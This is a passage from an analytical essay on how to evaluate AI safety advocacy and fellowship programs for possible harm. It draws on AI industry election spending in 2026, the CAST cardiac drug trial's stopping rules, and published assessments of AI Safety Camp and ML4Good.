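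The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Of that, $21.3 million went to supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's state legislature and lost the Democratic primary in June. Because the $21.3 million covers both sides, it doesn't show how much the industry spent against him. By late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, but Leading the Future had also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations.

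The industry did badly in the November midterms. Cryptocurrency and AI companies, whose spending White (2026) counts together in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, backed the losing side in nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning. Across those 12 races, they spent $74.7 million on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning sides. White's longer analysis, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), found that the super PACs were undefeated only in races they were certain to win. AI super PACs also lost their biggest general election bet, in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

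These losses don't establish that the industry's money backfired. If the money had no effect and each of the 12 races was a coin toss, the industry's side would still lose nine or more about 7% of the time. Real races also tend to swing the same way, which makes lopsided results more likely. Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost, in a year when Democrats won control of Congress. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) gives anger about data centers as one reason for the Democrats' success. That anger could have hurt pro-industry candidates without any help from people worried about extinction, so safety groups can't assume they caused the results.

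### Three ways to test whether a campaign caused its opposition

**Compare places or legislators.** A safety group could choose 12 states, match them in pairs by party control and past technology laws, and toss a coin to decide which state in each pair gets a campaign. Suppose support for an AI safety bill among Republican legislators falls from 40% to 30% in the campaign states and from 40% to 36% in the others. The estimated effect of the campaign is then

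(30 − 40) − (36 − 40) = −6 percentage points

With so few states, consistency across the pairs matters more than the average. If the campaign had no effect, there would be a 1 in 64 chance of support falling further in the campaign state in all six pairs. With only four pairs, the chance would be 1 in 16, which most researchers would not accept as evidence of an effect.

A group that has already campaigned probably chose states that were about to vote on a bill. Companies would have lobbied in those states anyway, so if the group compares them with states that had no bill, the campaign will seem to have caused opposition that the bill caused. The best comparison is with states that had a similar bill but no campaign.

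The group could instead choose at random which legislators hear from organized constituents. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 40% to 30%, it would need about 700 legislators, split evenly between those who hear from constituents and a comparison half. That is roughly a tenth of all state legislators in the United States. Legislators also talk to one another, so part of the effect would reach the comparison half and the study would underestimate it. Comparing states has a similar weakness when opponents raise money nationally, because if a bill in New York leads donors to spend in every state, New York will look no worse than the others.

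**Track opinion by party around a dated event.** An event such as the April attack could push one party's voters away from regulation and make AI a partisan issue. De Simone says that PauseAI US wants to avoid this "at all costs", because it happened to climate policy in the United States. The quantity to watch is the change in the gap between the parties:

(Democrats after − Republicans after) − (Democrats before − Republicans before)

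If support for regulation went from 75% to 76% among Democrats and from 65% to 58% among Republicans, the gap between the parties would widen by 8 points. With 450 people from each party in each poll, the 95% interval for that change would run from about −0.5 to +16.5 points, so even a shift this large could be chance. Ordinary polls of around 1,300 people, like the two that the Annenberg Public Policy Center ran before and after the April attack, can therefore detect only a very large change.

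A lot of other news also breaks in the months between two polls. A poll that interviews people every day is better, because researchers can compare the week before the attack with the week after it. They should make the same comparison for 20 or 30 weeks in which nothing special happened. If the gap often widens by 8 points in those weeks too, the attack probably had little to do with the change.

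Opponents sometimes explain why they organized, but they have a reason to name the least popular people on the other side. A company that opposes regulation because it would be expensive may prefer to talk about violent extremists. If opponents would blame a safety campaign whether or not it provoked them, their blame is weak evidence that it did. Statements to people they had no need to impress, such as a private appeal to donors or a memo from before the campaign became famous, are more useful. Leicht reports that senior officials in the Trump administration watch how safety funders support policy groups and readily dismiss advice linked to those funders. Officials saying in private that they rejected a proposal because of who funded it would be good evidence of harm.

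### Did safety advocacy create Leading the Future?

The order of events already rules out some explanations:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Joep Meindertsma founds PauseAI |
| 2024 | Two former PauseAI activists found Stop AI |
| Mid-2025 | The Senate rejects the moratorium on state AI laws |
| August 2025 | Leading the Future launches with more than $100 million |
| September 2025 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appears |
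| November 2025 | OpenAI locks down its offices |
| April 2026 | Someone firebombs Altman's home |

The threats and attacks can't have caused the launch, and the book could have only if donors were reacting to its advance publicity. These events could have affected how much the network raised later. An evaluator could check this by looking for jumps in donations after each one.

Earlier advocacy remains one of several possible causes. AI companies had a strong financial interest in avoiding regulation, and they were growing richer, so they could afford to spend more. Congress had just failed to protect them from state laws, mainly because of opposition from the populist right. State legislators were also writing AI bills for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as protecting children. Any of these could have led to a super PAC even without a safety movement.

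The cryptocurrency industry also spent heavily on the 2026 elections, although no movement was warning that cryptocurrency would cause human extinction. A wealthy industry facing costly regulation apparently doesn't need such a movement to provoke it. The comparison is imperfect because cryptocurrency had critics of its own, but it makes it very likely that AI companies would have organized even without AI safety advocacy.

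Safety advocates may still have affected the size and targets of the spending. An evaluator could compare candidates who had sponsored laws on catastrophic AI risks with those who had sponsored AI laws on matters such as deepfakes, matching them by party and by how competitive their seats were. If industry money went mainly against the first group, safety advocacy probably drew it there, whereas equal spending against both would mean the industry was opposing regulation in general. The fight over Bores suggests that safety advocacy drew the money, but he is a single case, and companies may have singled him out because his bill would have cost them more, whoever had asked for it.

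Even if advocacy did attract the opposition, it has not necessarily backfired. Suppose a bill has a 10% chance of passing without a campaign. The campaign would raise this to 40%, but it provokes an industry response that lowers the chance to 25%. The campaign has still helped. It would have backfired only if the response had pushed the chance below 10%, or had hurt other bills' chances by more than the campaign improved this one's. Bores told Sledge that the spending for and against him had served to "elevate the issue of AI", which might make the next bill easier to pass. Bores lost his race, so he has a motive to believe this, and nobody has yet measured whether the spending had that effect.

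## Deciding when to change or stop a program

Evidence of harm is useful only if someone acts on it. Scared Straight programs continued for decades after trials had found that they increased crime. Medical researchers try to avoid this by deciding before a trial begins who will check the results, when, and what results would make them stop the trial. For example, researchers in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) stopped giving patients two heart drugs because the drugs were killing them.

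### How CAST found the harm

Many heart attack survivors have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Patients with frequent extra beats die at about four times the rate of others. In the 1980s doctors began to prescribe encainide and flecainide, which suppress these beats, and most assumed the drugs would therefore save lives. A pilot trial confirmed that the drugs suppressed the beats and found no major toxicity.

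The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored CAST to find out whether treated patients lived longer. Patients first tried one or more of three drugs (the third was moricizine). Only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80% stayed in the comparison, so treatment had already worked by the measure doctors relied on. The researchers then randomly assigned these patients to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo.

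The independent monitoring board for the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial met in March 1987, three months before the first patient enrolled. The investigators had planned to test only for benefit. According to DeMets and Friedman, in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, the board asked for stronger evidence of benefit and added a boundary for harm, though it did not expect to need one. It called this boundary "advisory" so that it could stop the trial earlier or later if other evidence justified it.

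| Meeting | Patients compared | Sudden deaths, drug | Sudden deaths, placebo | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1988 | All three drugs | 19 | 3 | Wait six months |
| April 1989 | Encainide and flecainide | 33 | 9 | Stop both drugs |
| April 1991 | Moricizine, first two weeks | 12 | 3 | Meet again in three months |
| July 1991 | Moricizine, first two weeks | 15 | 3 | Stop the trial |

At the September 1988 meeting, the board saw the groups only as "Drug X" and "Drug Y", to keep its members objective. Only 22 deaths had been reported, about 5% of the number expected by the end, and the board decided to wait. The deaths were split 19 to 3, which would have crossed the boundary for harm. But clinics had not yet reported all their deaths, and the late reports brought the count to 22 to 10, which would not have crossed it. If the drugs had no effect, chance would produce a split at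 least as bad as 19 to 3 in about one trial in 2,300, and one at least as bad as 22 to 10 in about one in 40.

The trial's data center checked the results every month, and in late January 1989 it warned the sponsor that the gap between the groups had widened. The board learned which group was which in a conference call on March 2. It asked the center to verify the treatment codes and search the clinics for unreported deaths, then met in April and recommended dropping both drugs. The sponsor learned of the recommendation that day, and the investigators learned of it the next day. By then, 56 of 730 patients on the two drugs had died (7.7%), against 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%), according to *Preliminary report* (1989). The relative risk of death was 2.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5.

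A doctor with 20 such patients would have expected one or two deaths in ten months with the drugs and perhaps one without them, a difference nobody would notice in practice. Milder side effects gave no warning either, as the final analysis, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), found no difference between the groups in fainting, angina or the need for a pacemaker.

The board kept moricizine in the trial because it worked differently from the other two drugs and early results slightly favored it. In the first part of the trial, every patient had received a drug during the tryout, so nobody could tell whether the tryout itself was dangerous. The board changed this so that half the patients received a placebo for those two weeks. In the final count, 17 patients died suddenly on moricizine during the tryout and 3 on placebo. A fellowship study that compares only admitted and rejected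 applicants has a problem similar to the one in the first part of the trial, because it cannot detect harm that the application process does to both groups.

### Job placement is also a surrogate outcome

A surrogate outcome is an early, easily measured result that researchers use in place of the outcome that matters. Extra heartbeats appealed to researchers as a surrogate because they predicted death. A result that predicts death can still be a poor surrogate, because a treatment may remove the warning sign without removing the danger, or may do harm that the surrogate does not measure.

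AI safety programs rely on surrogates too. ARENA, which teaches machine learning for safety work, reports on whether it finds good participants, improves their skills, connects them to the field and speeds up their careers. Its report on the May and June 2026 course gives an average enjoyment score of 8.8 out of 10. A job in AI safety is closer than enjoyment to the real goal of lowering risk from AI, but it is still a surrogate. A program could place many people in safety jobs and still increase the risk if their research mainly speeds up capabilities or leads a company to release a dangerous model.

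CAST's researchers could count deaths, but nobody can count the AI catastrophes a fellowship has prevented. Ryan Kidd of MATS has warned that near-term measures may be highly misleading for this reason. This is a good reason not to rely on placement alone, but programs still need to measure something. If ten fellowships each ran an admissions lottery, evaluators could check whether those that raised placement most also raised expert ratings of people's later work. If they didn't, funders should stop treating placement as a sign of success. The ratings would also be a surrogate, but they would be harder to raise just by finding people jobs.

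### A procedure to agree on before launch

A program can base its harm measure on its harm hypothesis and then agree on the rest of the procedure. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Decision | Fellowship | Advertising campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Harm measure | Capabilities jobs among lottery winners and an equal number of losers | Support for the proposed law among the governing party's voters |
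| When to look | When 20 people from the two groups combined have taken such jobs, and again at 40 | Before the campaign, then after one, two and three months |
| Threshold | Winners hold at least 15 of the first 20 jobs, or 27 of the first 40 | Support is lower in towns with the advertisements, by more than chance would explain after allowing for three looks |
| Action | Admit no new cohort until the board has reviewed the case | Withdraw the advertisements |
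| Who can order it | A board outside the program | A board outside the campaign |

The board can be small. A recent heart surgery protocol, *Convergent Hybrid Ablation Versus Catheter Ablation in Patients With Persistent Atrial Fibrillation*, requires at least three senior experts with no ties to the sponsor or the trial. They meet yearly and whenever a safety concern arises. A fellowship might choose a statistician, a safety researcher who never hires its fellows, and a critic of field-building.

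Giving the board real power is harder. CAST's board could only make recommendations, but the sponsor followed them. A fellowship's staff might find reasons to wait for one more cohort, because stopping the program would end their own jobs. The funder could prevent this by making its next payment depend on the board's consent. Funders may also be reluctant to admit that a grant did harm, so the board should be free to publish its recommendations.

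Boards also need up-to-date data, as the late death reports in CAST showed. Fellows may update their online profiles sooner than unsuccessful applicants, so staff should search for everyone's current job just before each review of the data.

### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

If a program has no effect and the board tests for one at the usual 5% level, the board has a 5% chance of wrongly finding an effect. If it looks five times as the data accumulate and acts on any significant result, the chance rises to about 14%. This is less than the 23% it would be if each look used only new data, because each look includes the data from earlier ones. The false results are split evenly between apparent benefit and apparent harm.

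Stopping rules correct for this by demanding stronger evidence at each look. The two best-known versions for five equally spaced looks are:

| Look | No correction: stop if p is below | Pocock's rule | O'Brien and Fleming's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| Second | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| Third | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| Fourth | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| Fifth | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.041 |
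| Chance of any false result | 14% | 5% | 5% |

O'Brien and Fleming's rule makes it very hard to stop early, which suits claims of benefit. Pocock's rule allows earlier stops and may suit harm better. CAST used a more flexible method that DeMets had developed with Gordon Lan. The board fixes the total chance of a false result in advance and uses up part of it at each look, depending on how much of the expected information has arrived:

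information fraction = events so far / events expected by the end

Unlike the rules in the table, this method lets a board add an extra meeting when the results look worrying.

The fellowship thresholds above use a simpler calculation. If the program has no effect and the groups are the same size, each new capabilities worker is equally likely to have won or lost the lottery. The chance that winners hold at least 15 of the first 20 jobs is then 2.1%, and the chance of crossing either threshold is 3.4%. If the program doubles the share of people who do capabilities work, the board has a 30% chance of noticing at the first look and a 57% chance of noticing by the second. If 6% of winners and 3% of losers do capabilities work, the first look would come after about 220 people in each group and the second after about 440.

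A board that found this too slow could accept more false alarms. Lowering the first threshold to 14 raises the chance of catching a doubling at that look from 30% to 48%, and the chance of pausing a harmless program from 2% to 6%. DeMets and Friedman point out that boards need not require evidence of harm to be as strong as evidence of benefit. That seems right for a fellowship if a pause means losing one cohort and an undetected harm could last for years.

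Another drawback of stopping early is that people tend to stop when the results look most extreme. In CAST's preliminary figures, arrhythmia deaths and cardiac arrests were 3.6 times as common on the two drugs as on placebo. Including the late reports lowered the ratio to about 2.6. The drugs were still clearly dangerous, but a board with weaker evidence could stop a program for a harm that mostly disappears when the last data arrive.

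### Weighing possible benefit against possible harm

A funder usually has to decide before the evidence is clear. The basic rule is to continue if

probability of benefit × size of benefit > probability of harm × size of harm

A program might have a 60% chance of doing good and a 40% chance of doing harm, with the harm twice as large as the benefit. If the benefit counts as 1, the expected value is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so the funder should stop the program even though it will probably do good. For the expected value to be positive, the chance of benefit would have to exceed two thirds.

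Many programs may have little effect, good or bad. Suppose a program has a 50% chance of doing good, a 30% chance of having no effect and a 20% chance of doing harm twice as large as the good. If the good counts as 1, the expected value is 0.5 − 0.4, or +0.1. Even with a positive expected value, the funder should continue only if the money would not do more good elsewhere.

Kidd has suggested that people who expect disaster by default might want to fund many speculative projects, because such projects could help more than they could hurt. This argument works for projects with very large effects. If the risk of catastrophe is already 90%, a project can add at most 10 percentage points but could in principle remove 90. But a fellowship that might change the risk by a hundredth of a point could raise it or lower it by that amount, so pessimism about AI is no reason to worry less about the fellowship's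 side effects.

### When a study is worth its cost

A study is worth paying for only if some result would change what the funder does. Take the program with an expected value of −0.2, and treat that as its value per year. Without more evidence the funder should close it, which gives a value of 0. Now imagine a study that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the program is good or harmful. The funder would keep a good program with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and mistakenly keep a harmful one with probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The expected value becomes

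0.48 × 1 − 0.08 × 2 = 0.32 per year

If one unit of benefit is worth $1 million to the funder, the study is worth up to $320,000 for each year the program would run afterwards. Looking up past applicants would cost far less.

If a study requires the program to keep running, the study's budget leaves out the harm the program may do in the meantime. Two more years at −0.2 a year would add 0.4 in expected harm, and the program would need to run for another year and a quarter after the study to make up for it. People who expect very powerful AI within three years should therefore strongly prefer studies of past cohorts.

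Some studies are not worth doing because no result would change the decision. If a program has a 95% chance of doing good and a 5% chance of doing twice as much harm, even an unfavorable result from the same study would not justify closing it. The result would more likely be wrong than right, and the expected value of continuing would still be positive. Only a more accurate study could change the decision. This is the best defense of programs that decline to evaluate themselves, but it depends on already being 95% sure that the program does good, and programs without comparison groups have little basis for such confidence.

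### When changing a program beats stopping it

Changing a program makes sense when the harm comes from a part that the program can remove without losing most of the benefit. Suppose the fellowship with an expected value of −0.2 stops inviting recruiters from capabilities teams, and this halves the possible harm and reduces the possible benefit by a tenth. Its expected value becomes 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 1, or +0.14, so changing it is better than stopping it or leaving it alone.

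The estimate can be no more reliable than the guess about what causes the harm. CAST's board had sensible reasons to keep moricizine after dropping the other two drugs, but moricizine also proved dangerous. Defenders of a failing program can nearly always propose a new version, so the program's board should set a date for checking the revised program and say in advance what result would end it.

Evidence of harm can also lead people to stop too much. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that medical guidelines extended CAST's warning to related drugs and to kinds of heart disease that the trial had not studied. Most CAST patients had recently had a heart attack, and few had received the procedures now used to restore blood flow to the heart. Likewise, harm from one fellowship that places people at leading AI companies would be a reason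 to examine similar fellowships, but a weak reason to close a course for civil servants.

### Who should do the evaluating

Kidd responded to the audit of 17 programs by pointing to Coefficient Giving's unpublished investigations of MATS. He also doubted that an independent analysis would necessarily be better. He argued that Coefficient Giving employs most of the best grantmakers and evaluators in AI safety, and that judging a program requires detailed technical knowledge and a view of how AI will develop. He gave the dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example.

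His critics replied that grantmakers choose the best of the available options, which is a different job from measuring what a program changed. One noted that GiveWell recommends health programs but relies on specialists to measure their effects. Another doubted that AI safety experts are especially good at measuring impact, since few have trained in it. Critics also wanted the results published so that applicants could choose between programs, other donors could use the findings, and outsiders could find mistakes, none of which a private investigation allows, however good it is.

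The two sides agree more than it first appears. Kidd also said that an independent analysis by a capable team would obviously be better, and that he would fund a "GiveWell for AI safety" himself if it weren't a conflict of interest. His remaining objection is that few people have the skills to do it.

The objection applies mainly to the parts of an evaluation that require deep knowledge of the field, such as deciding whether an interpretability paper made the world safer. Counting how many fellows and narrowly rejected applicants work on pretraining mostly takes patience and a clear definition of pretraining work. An independent team could publish these counts, then ask a panel of AI safety experts with differing views to judge how much the outcomes matter.

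The history of the heart drugs is another reason for independence. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts Holman's argument that drug companies' financial interests had heavily biased the earlier research in their favor. CAST's sponsor was a public institute with no drug to sell. Coefficient Giving does not profit from MATS, but it chose to fund the program, so evidence that MATS does harm would also be evidence that Coefficient Giving had chosen badly.

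A funder can still publish its own assessments. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (June 2026) presented four "lookbacks", which compare the results of past grants with what GiveWell had expected. One commenter on the audit wanted Coefficient Giving to do the same for its grants of more than $10 million. Grantmakers might write less frankly if they knew grantees would read everything, but they could publish the figures and keep their opinions of individuals private.

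### AI Safety Camp's assessment

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small research teams for a few weeks. Its organizers commissioned an assessment from Arb Research and published it in full. Kidd thinks that they did so because they were struggling to raise money, and that well-funded programs have little reason to do the same. If so, funders could make publishing an assessment a condition of large grants.

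The main evaluator, Sam Holton, had no connection with the camp, though both of Arb's directors were alumni and the organizers could comment on a draft. Holton and Yagudin surveyed participants and separately traced 101 people from three camps to find out how many had become AI safety researchers because of the camp.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Traced participants who first published on AI or AI safety after the camp | 21 of 101 (20.8%) |
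| Those among them who plausibly changed career because of it | 8 of 101 (7.9%) |
| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 4 of 24 (16.7%) |
| The same four as a share of all participants | 4 of 249 (1.6%) |

They considered 7.9% the most reasonable figure and were 70% confident that the true rate was between 5% and 10%. With about 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, their middle estimates were $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. For comparison, they estimated that paying someone to train in AI safety for a year would cost $53,000.

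Publishing the 1.6% alongside the more favorable figures was unusually candid. Eight people out of 101 is a small number, so the exact 95% interval for that share is wide, from about 3.5% to 15%. With the same budgets, that widens the range for the cost per researcher to between $4,000 and $86,000. There was no comparison group, so these figures also depend on Holton's judgment of what the eight would have done without the camp.

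The assessment is nearly useless as a check for harm. Holton and Yagudin state that they assumed the camp had no negative effects on participants or the field, and that more AI safety research is good. They quote the organizers' list of alumni positions, which includes jobs at OpenAI and DeepMind but doesn't describe the work. While tracing the 101 careers, they could have looked for capabilities jobs with little extra work.

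### ML4Good's assessment

The assessment that ML4Good published in response to the audit has no comparison group either. But ML4Good chose its outcome measures before surveying alumni (though not before the courses ran), which made it harder to pick whichever measure looked best. It also reported its methods' weaknesses alongside the main result.

More money now depends on such assessments. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, lists a two-year grant of £709,496 (about $955,000) to ML4Good. A typical ML4Good bootcamp has cost about €30,000 for some 20 participants, or €1,500 each. An estimated 5% to 10% of AI Safety Camp participants become safety researchers because of the camp. At that rate, an ML4Good bootcamp would cost €15,000 to €30,000 per new researcher. ML4Good's rate could easily be different, because it runs a short course and AI Safety Camp runs research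 projects.

ML4Good has enough applicants to add the comparison group it has promised. It has interviewed about 40 applicants for each bootcamp and admitted about half, so with 12 bootcamps a year it would have roughly 240 people in each group. Detecting a rise from 45% to 60% in the share with safety jobs would take 170 per group, provided the groups were otherwise alike. They would not be entirely alike, because ML4Good sometimes admits everyone who meets a fixed standard and rejects the rest. It could solve that problem by drawing lots among ten borderline applicants for five places at each bootcamp, but this would add only 60 people a year to each group, so the study would need about three years of admissions.
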